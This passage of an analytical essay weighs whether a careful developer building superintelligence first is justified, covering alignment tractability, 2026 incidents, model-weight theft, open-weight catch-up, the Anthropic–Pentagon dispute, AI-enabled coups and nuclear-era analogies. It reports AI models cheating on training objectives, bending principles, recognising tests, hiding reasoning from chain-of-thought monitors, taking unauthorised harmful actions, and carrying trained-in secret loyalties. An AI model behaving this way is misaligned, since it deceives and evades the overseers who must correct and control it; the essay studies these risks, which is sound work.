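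The argument from speed is also more compatible with premise 1 than Aguirre's conclusion suggests. If a system is aligned with its builder's aims and then becomes too fast for anyone to supervise, it would presumably keep pursuing those aims. People would then be far better off if the builder had been kind. According to the executive summary of Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, such an AI might treat people well or might not, but the future would belong to it. That would be a serious loss even if it treated people well, but they would lose more if it did not. The harm is fully independent of who holds the system only if alignment also fails.

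Aguirre also concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible if developers used formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. The concession matters for judging a careful developer, because his claim that control is impossible applies to the way AI is built now. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the paper touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

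### The case that alignment is tractable

Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable because he thinks the pessimists imagine a system that pursues one narrow goal with total consistency, which isn't what developers have found. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and in his view they pick up a range of humanlike motives and characters from it. Further training then brings some of these forward and suppresses others.

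He admits that this could still go badly wrong. For example, a model might learn how an AI is supposed to behave from science fiction about machines that rebel. But he treats such failures as problems for research. His remedies include training models on written principles, studying their internal workings, monitoring them in use, and publishing what goes wrong.

Some researchers have become even more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under human control. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both changes of mind but argues that some of the biggest problems remain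 far from solved.

The best evidence against relying on humanlike character comes from one of Amodei's competitors. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes two ways developers now train models to be aligned. One is to reward behaviour that fits written principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. The other, which is closer to Amodei's hope, builds on the decent attitudes a model has already absorbed from human writing. Pachocki says further training can spoil this second approach. If developers push a model hard enough towards very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its good principles until they permit whatever achieves the objective.

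People do this too, and most of them aren't dangerous. But developers are training their models on harder and harder objectives, so the pressure is increasing. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worries that models may gain intelligence faster than they become reliably aligned.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, takes a position between Amodei's and MIRI's. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview from June 2026, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human level to something much more capable. The same month, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Timaeus had founded a nonprofit, Sequent, because "alignment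 is not on track".

Even if alignment is tractable, as Amodei believes, researchers may not solve it before the first superintelligence exists. Irving expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. Amodei thinks AI smarter than Nobel laureates may be one or two years away, and he would start with laws that require companies to disclose risks, then use those disclosures to design stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this plan dangerously naive given his own timetable, because governments move slowly.

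### Whether the extinction story assumes too much

Other critics think the whole scenario rests on bad assumptions. An essay in the magazine Persuasion disputes three: that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop goals of their own.

Intelligence may well not be a single quantity, and MIRI's argument doesn't require it to be. A lawyer who passes the bar exam needs many other abilities to practise law, and so would an AI. MIRI's argument is about particular abilities, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. Pachocki similarly writes that AI doesn't have to exceed every human ability to be very dangerous, only enough of them.

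The essay is also right that hardly anything improves forever, but MIRI's case requires only that the limit be well above human ability. Go programs may have a limit too, but they passed every human player long ago. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would give AI systems goals by accident while training them to succeed at difficult tasks. A critic would need to explain why such training would not have this effect, and the essay's ridicule of rebellious robots doesn't do that.

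Another objection is that even if AI had the wrong goals, people would not die as a result. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often end up cooperating with or avoiding each other. This is plausible for AI systems that people could still hurt or help. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because the argument is about agents that all have power, and it is disputed whether people would have any left. The post does show that losing control and going extinct are different events, which many estimates of the danger treat as one.

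### People as the nearer danger

In May 2023, the leaders of several AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner. They thought the greatest risks from technology had always come from the people who controlled it and used it to accumulate wealth and power, and they pointed out that the signatories were well placed to do the same.

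They assumed that runaway AI was a long way off and would need an unpredictable scientific advance. That was reasonable in 2023, but much harder to hold now that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to increasingly drive its own development within a few years. Narayanan has since written, with two colleagues, that AI is a transformative technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still treat alignment as only one defence among many and want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central.

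*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) argues that fear of independent machines has distracted people from the "far more obvious risks" of human misuse. It gives little credence to the idea that AI could act on its own motivations. It also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people use the word both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that disobeys its instructions.

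The complaint about the word "alignment" is fair, but the narrower meaning avoids it. A model that helps a terrorist as asked is being misused, while a model that doesn't act as its developers intended is misaligned. Misalignment doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. The article itself explains that when developers fail to notice cheating during training, they reward it, and the model then cheats in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares fear much the same mechanism in a far more capable system.

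Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks people have exaggerated the risk of an AI takeover. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control", because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive.

If these critics are right about current AI, premise 1 is well supported for now, because a tool that does what its user wants will do more harm in worse hands. But a nearer danger isn't necessarily larger or longer lasting. Misuse could be the main problem for some years and loss of control after that, in which case who holds the technology would matter a lot at first and then less.

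Misuse may also be hard to separate from loss of control. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent deliberately trained to do harm will probably go beyond what its operator intended. A criminal who thought of such an agent as a tool might lose control of it sooner than a careful laboratory would lose control of its own.

### The evidence in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI models took harmful or unauthorised actions that their developers had not intended, including some that affected outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Breakthrough Journal replies that these models were in tests designed to push them to their limits, and that no released product with reasonable safeguards has shown dangerous misalignment. The reply has some force for the products that people use today. But a laboratory will have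 its first superintelligence in-house before releasing it, so how models behave during testing is relevant to whether the builder could keep control.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then checked the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

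The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. The fact that a cage has held a lion cub is poor evidence that it would hold an adult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The July result therefore gives us little information about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

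Limited capability also offers protection, but that protection is running out. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

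Developers also have less insight into their models than they hoped. Many models work through a problem in words before they answer, and OpenAI checks for bad intentions mainly by reading this reasoning, known as the chain of thought. The company avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning, so that models have no incentive to hide anything there. The essay in Persuasion cites chatbots' visible reasoning as proof that AI is easier to understand than ever, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without putting any of it into words.

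He thinks OpenAI may be able to repair this, but the weakness of monitoring is partly why he warns that no laboratory is ready to keep scaling at full speed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He strongly believes a good outcome is possible, but thinks it probably requires the whole industry to act differently. Both men work for companies that are trying to build these systems, so their doubts are hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology. Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation, but that would not explain why METR, which sells no AI models, found the evidence of safety so weak.

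### How much the holder matters

A short calculation can put loss of control and misuse together. Let *p* be the chance that the builder can control the system, and *b* the chance that a holder who does control it misuses it disastrously. Control fails with probability 1 − *p*. Control succeeds and the holder then misuses the system with probability *p* × *b*. The chance of disaster is therefore

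(1 − *p*) + *p* × *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 for a bad holder and 0.1 for a good one. These values and the values of *p* in the table are only illustrative.

| Chance of control (*p*) | Disaster with a bad holder | Disaster with a good holder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

When control is likely, replacing the bad holder with the good one lowers the risk of disaster by 36 percentage points, which is a strong reason to care who wins. When control is unlikely, the same change lowers it by only 8 points, and disaster remains probable with either holder. The difference is always *p* multiplied by the gap between the two values of *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares would put *p* close to zero for present methods, so in their view the difference almost disappears, even if the rival is very bad.

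Many researchers would choose a much higher *p*. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey saw about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. If losing control nearly always meant extinction, someone with that view would have to put *p* at about 0.9 or higher, and would have good reason to care who the holder was. If people often survived the loss of control, the same 10% would be compatible with a much lower *p*. According to MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the danger at both 10% and more than 50%, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as a measurement.

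The formula counts every loss of control as a disaster, which conflicts with the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If only half of such losses are disastrous and *p* is 0.2, the chance of disaster falls sharply, to 0.50 with the bad holder and 0.42 with the good one, but the difference between the holders is still 0.08. Expecting a superintelligence to leave people alone is therefore a reason to be less afraid of building one, but not a reason to care more about who builds it.

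A defender can fairly object that the table gives both holders the same *p*. A careful holder may test more thoroughly, stop when something looks wrong and spend more on alignment, which would raise *p* as well as lower *b*. If *p* is 0.2 for the bad holder and 0.3 for the good one, the chance of disaster falls from 0.90 with the bad holder to 0.73 with the good one. Better intentions account for 8 percentage points of the drop and better control for the other 9. If Pachocki is right that agents trained for malicious purposes are especially likely to exceed their orders, the bad holder's *p* may be below 0.2.

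How far a developer's care can raise *p* depends on how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that if they are well beyond that, the outlook is grim whoever is in front. A developer that claims to be the safer holder therefore has to show that its precautions would work on a superintelligence, not just that it takes more of them than its rivals. It would also have to weigh any gain against the possibility that racing lowers *p* for everyone.

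## Whether the first holder stays the only holder

A developer can keep complete control of its AI systems and still lose the technology to other people. Its employees may pass on secrets, its competitors may copy it, and its government may overrule it. Premise 2 fails in any of these cases, even if alignment is easy. A developer that wants to build first because it is careful should therefore be able to say how long it expects to have the technology to itself, and who will probably get it next.

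### Theft

The best-known theft of a dangerous technology was from the American atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, had fled the Nazis to Britain and went to the United States in 1943 with a group of British scientists who joined the project. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

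The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, so the monopoly ended about four years sooner than Washington expected. Fuchs was only partly responsible. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Its scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors.

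Fuchs spied out of conviction, not for money. This should worry AI laboratories that recruit people with a strong sense of mission, since such a person may decide the mission requires giving the work away.

An AI model would be worth more to a thief than Fuchs's notes were to Moscow. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, counted 38 ways to steal such a file and concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei was still calling for a crackdown on weight theft in September 2026. However, a thief would get only one model, not the people who could build the next one, and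 at the present pace the stolen model might be out of date within a year.

### Imitation and release

Competitors can close much of the gap without stealing anything. How fast this happens is easiest to see in *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Once an open-weight model can do something that only one company's models could do before, that company has lost its monopoly for good, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

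Catching up currently takes months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay may be longer in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The most recent figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

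These figures compare models that the public can use. A laboratory may have had an ability for some time before releasing a model with it, so its real head start could be longer.

Distillation, the practice that Bessent called stealing, may explain some of the imitators' speed. The Japanese trade site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House stepped up its accusations in late July, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on Chinese models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American companies have become better at preventing it, partly by hiding their models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek is said to be having trouble as a result. These defenses and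 tighter limits on renting advanced chips could together widen the gap to nine months.

Tom's Hardware also cites an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, which seems a large difference for a delay of 93 days. Both the difference and the delay could be right, because Raschka measures how long ago the best closed model had the score that an open one has now. If closed models have improved a great deal since then, the gap in ability can be wide even though the delay is short.

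A nine-month lead would be long enough to repair a lot of software before others get a model that can attack it, but too short to prepare a country for a new kind of biological weapon. Developers also shorten their own lead by selling access to their models to fund their research, because rivals can train on the models' answers.

### What a government can take

The American government and military began using Claude in 2024, much of it through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that the company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and lets the user order a strike from the same screen. Claude supplied the language model, which appears to have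 let analysts question the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Bloomberg reported that military staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, disputes this and thinks human error is more likely, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. In June, Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike. A developer that can't find out whether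 its model helped choose a target does not, in practice, decide how the military uses it.

Anthropic had tried to keep control over two uses. The terms the Pentagon accepted in July 2025 excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" instead. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them.

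The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. He objected to companies making such decisions. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," he said in a statement that Common Dreams quoted.

This argument should appeal to many people who want democracies to hold powerful AI, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But a promise to do only what is lawful offers less protection when the law permits what people fear.

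Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to make Anthropic remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Instead, on 27 February, Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" a few days later.

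Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In August a federal judge in California set aside a designation made under a statute about sabotage by adversaries, ruling that enforcing a contract in good faith is not sabotage. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a broader statute. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of the law, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike.

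In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

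A company can deny a government its own model and still have very little influence over what that government does with AI. Anthropic kept control of Claude in the sense that it refused and nobody forced it to change the model. The Pentagon still kept using Claude for months, including in operations against Iran. It told the BBC only on 5 October that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Sankar says that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google have replaced Claude, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The maker of an open-weight model has no technical means of stopping a use it dislikes. Similarly, when Google left the original Maven project in 2018 after its employees protested, Palantir took its place.

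The government can also make a company switch a model off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded it could comply only by disabling both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the apparent reason as a way around Fable's safeguards that had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Fortune, 2026) confirms the episode and Fable 5's return on 1 July. The government had lifted the ban after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

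Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants them to do so through a transparent legal process, and it did not think this was one. The power to block a model is less frightening than the power to use it and may well make people safer, but it means that no American developer holds its technology alone.

### When the people in charge change

Anyone who builds a weapon for a government they trust is also building it for that government's successors. Franklin Roosevelt started the American atomic bomb project, but Harry Truman decided to use the bomb. Truman knew almost nothing about the project while he was vice-president. The secretary of war gave him a full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt died. An administration can also change its demands while it is still in office. The one that had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025 demanded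 new ones the next year.

Control of a company can be just as uncertain. Parekh recalls that in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on a Friday and rehired him within the week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to choose who ran the company, but it could not use that power against the staff.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more deliberate takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the ministries running, and sometimes those soldiers and officials refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of the Moscow coup, which then collapsed.

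AI could remove the need for such help by doing the work itself. Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts, and those models might pass it on to the systems they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist.

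Maven gives some idea of how many people AI can replace. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Choosing targets is only a small part of what a coup would require, and the people using Maven still work under orders and the law. But a team of 20 has far fewer people who might refuse an illegal order than a staff of 2,000.

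Nobody has tried a coup of this sort, and Davidson and his colleagues are reasoning about AI much more capable than today's. They want developers to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties and to train models to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's insiders could corrupt all of it. The Pentagon favors using several suppliers too, for its own reasons. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research, said it would never again depend on one model, according to CSIS.

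Training models to refuse is harder to reconcile with the September ruling. The Pentagon's demand covered only lawful uses, so a model that refused to help with a coup would not have defied it. But under the majority's reading, almost any refusal a supplier trains into a model could make the supplier a security risk. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such changes.

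### How danger grows with the number of holders

A technology can gain new holders through theft, imitation or open release. How much this matters depends on what a single holder can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back once drawn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

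Bostrom hypothesizes that if invention continues, humanity will at some point invent a "black ball", a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than ten years. He sorts possible black balls into four types.

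| Type | What goes wrong | Holders it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and someone causes a disaster by accident | One |
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | An individual or small group can cause mass destruction, and someone wants to | One bad holder among many |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause mass destruction and have reasons to strike first | A few |
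| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Very many |

An uncontrollable superintelligence would be closest to the surprising strangelets, since one well-meaning builder would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The number of holders matters most for easy nukes, which Bostrom named after a thought experiment in which nuclear physics had turned out differently and people could make a bomb from common materials. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls such a discovery a "recipe for ruin". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he says he knows of none today but expects that people will find some, and that superintelligence would speed up the search. Some people would want to use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought weapons to kill nearly everyone on Earth.

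A simple formula shows how the danger grows. Suppose that *N* people or groups hold a technology, and that each has the same chance *r* of misusing it disastrously in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

If *r* is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Holders (*N*) | Chance of disaster in one year | In fifty years |
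|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The physician John Sotos published a version of this calculation in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). He used the scientific literature to estimate how many people might have the necessary biotechnology skills, and multiplied that number by the chance that each would use them to end civilisation. Even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology, he got a median survival time of decades to centuries. He suggested this might be why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

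Real chances of misuse are neither equal nor independent. Most people would never misuse the technology, and a few might be quite likely to. Inequality alone doesn't make the danger smaller. If 100 people out of a million each have a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year and everyone else has none, the yearly risk is still 63%. But inequality does change the remedy. Keeping the technology from 90 of those 100 people would lower the risk to under 10%, while in the equal case a similar reduction would require taking it away from about 900,000 people. Screening could therefore do a lot of good if anyone knew whom to screen out.

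Dependence between holders can make a much bigger difference. If the million holders were soldiers who would act only on one general's order, there would be only one decision, and the risk would be one in a million a year. Real holders fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because people influence and watch each other. The value of *r* is also a guess. If it were one in a billion, a million independent holders would produce a risk of only 0.1% a year.

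The formula also leaves out defence, because it counts a single misuse as a disaster. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the surroundings and on the order in which people invent things. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield was invented first. He also thinks some recipes might be nearly impossible to defend against, in which case the only protection would be not to discover them.

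### Too few holders or too many

Keeping a dangerous technology in very few hands can reduce the risk of destruction that comes with wide access. But the fewer the holders, the more everyone else depends on their goodwill, and the easier a coup becomes. Bostrom illustrated how far prevention might have to go with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that watches and listens for signs of forbidden work. He recognised that a tyrant could use the same system to stay in power.

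OpenAI favors wide access. Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a personal AGI. They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that people can make a powerful technology safe enough for general use by building "resilience" around it, as people did for cars with seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests.

Cars cause harm one crash at a time, so engineers could learn from each crash, and no driver could kill a whole city. Resilience would help much less if nuclear weapons were easy to make. In cybersecurity, though, wide access sometimes helps defenders. @IT reports that when the AI company Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight model GLM. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models make cyberattacks and biological attacks too easy. Some of its critics reply that anyone making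 a biological or nuclear weapon faces practical obstacles that a hacker does not.

Semafor notes that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so it matters whether they hold a technology or only use it. A personal AGI from OpenAI would presumably run on the company's own computers, where OpenAI could monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Billions of people would use the technology while OpenAI and its government held it. That would keep *N* small, which is good if the safeguards work, but it would leave the danger of tyranny much as it was. Publishing the weights would end OpenAI's control and make anyone with enough hardware a holder. Kimi K3 is too big to run on a home computer, so for now far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

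One compromise is to have a handful of holders, who could keep each other in check but might also collude. More holders would also give spies more places to steal the technology from. If *r* is one in a million, going from one holder to ten adds almost nothing to the risk of destruction. But a state at war may be much more likely than that to misuse a weapon. If *r* is one in a thousand, ten holders bring the risk to about 1% a year and 39% over fifty years.

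In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez argue that both fears are legitimate and that the debate has settled too early on choosing between them. They propose publicly backed research institutions with secure access to the most capable models and enough expertise to advise governments independently. This would let more people examine the technology without making all of them holders. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that the leading AI companies arguably started with much the same aim, until the cost of the work pushed them to take on profit-seeking investors.

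## Whether someone else would build it anyway

A developer who worries about how many others will get a technology usually assumes that if they refuse to build it, someone else will build it about as soon. This is the *inevitability premise*, premise 3 of the defence. People often support it with the weaker claim that nobody can keep an invention out of the world forever, which doesn't show that someone else would build it as soon. The physics of the atomic bomb is the same in every country, so somebody would probably have built one eventually, but not necessarily by 1945. If the first bomb had come in 1955 or 1965, other people would have been in power, probably without a world war to fight, and they might have had time to agree on rules.

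To show that a technology will arrive as soon without one's help, a developer has to know something about a particular rival. Four questions cover most of it:

- Can the rival build it?
- Does the rival intend to?
- How much later would the rival finish?
- Would the rival carry on if you stopped?

A country may have excellent physicists but no plan to build a bomb, or it may be planning to build one only because it has noticed that you are.

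### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard saw that a bomb might follow and that German scientists had a head start, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt.

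The fear peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed, correctly, that German scientists were as clever as his colleagues and had seen the same possibilities.

But in June 1942, the German leadership decided against a large atomic bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) summarises the reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the same workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. At almost the same time, the Americans moved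 from research to production. Compton had carefully assessed whether Germany could build a bomb, but he had only guessed that it was trying to.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. Its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements easily and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative", and that the Allies should not treat the conclusion as final while any real possibility of a German bomb remained.

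Groves had a point, because people who run a secret programme try to hide it. But a project on the American scale would have been very hard to hide, so the failure to find one was some evidence that it didn't exist. Suppose the Allies began with a 50% belief in a large German programme, and that in any year they had an 80% chance of seeing clear signs of one if it existed. After one year without signs, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. After two years it is about 4%. These inputs are invented, and a 4% chance of Hitler having an atomic bomb would still have been alarming. Groves could reasonably have carried on because of that risk, as long as he took the results of the search into account.

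The Allies sent the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists under Groves's command, with their advancing armies to find out whether Germany had an atomic bomb. The mission captured most of the leading German nuclear scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of documents, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*. In late November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

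### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the weapon was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also recalls in *Rotblat Account* thinking that the Germans were unlikely to finish first if the work was taking the Americans so long, with all their resources. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on the bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

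He seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. The security service first accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The accusation failed when he showed that agents had invented conversations, but the intelligence chief still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

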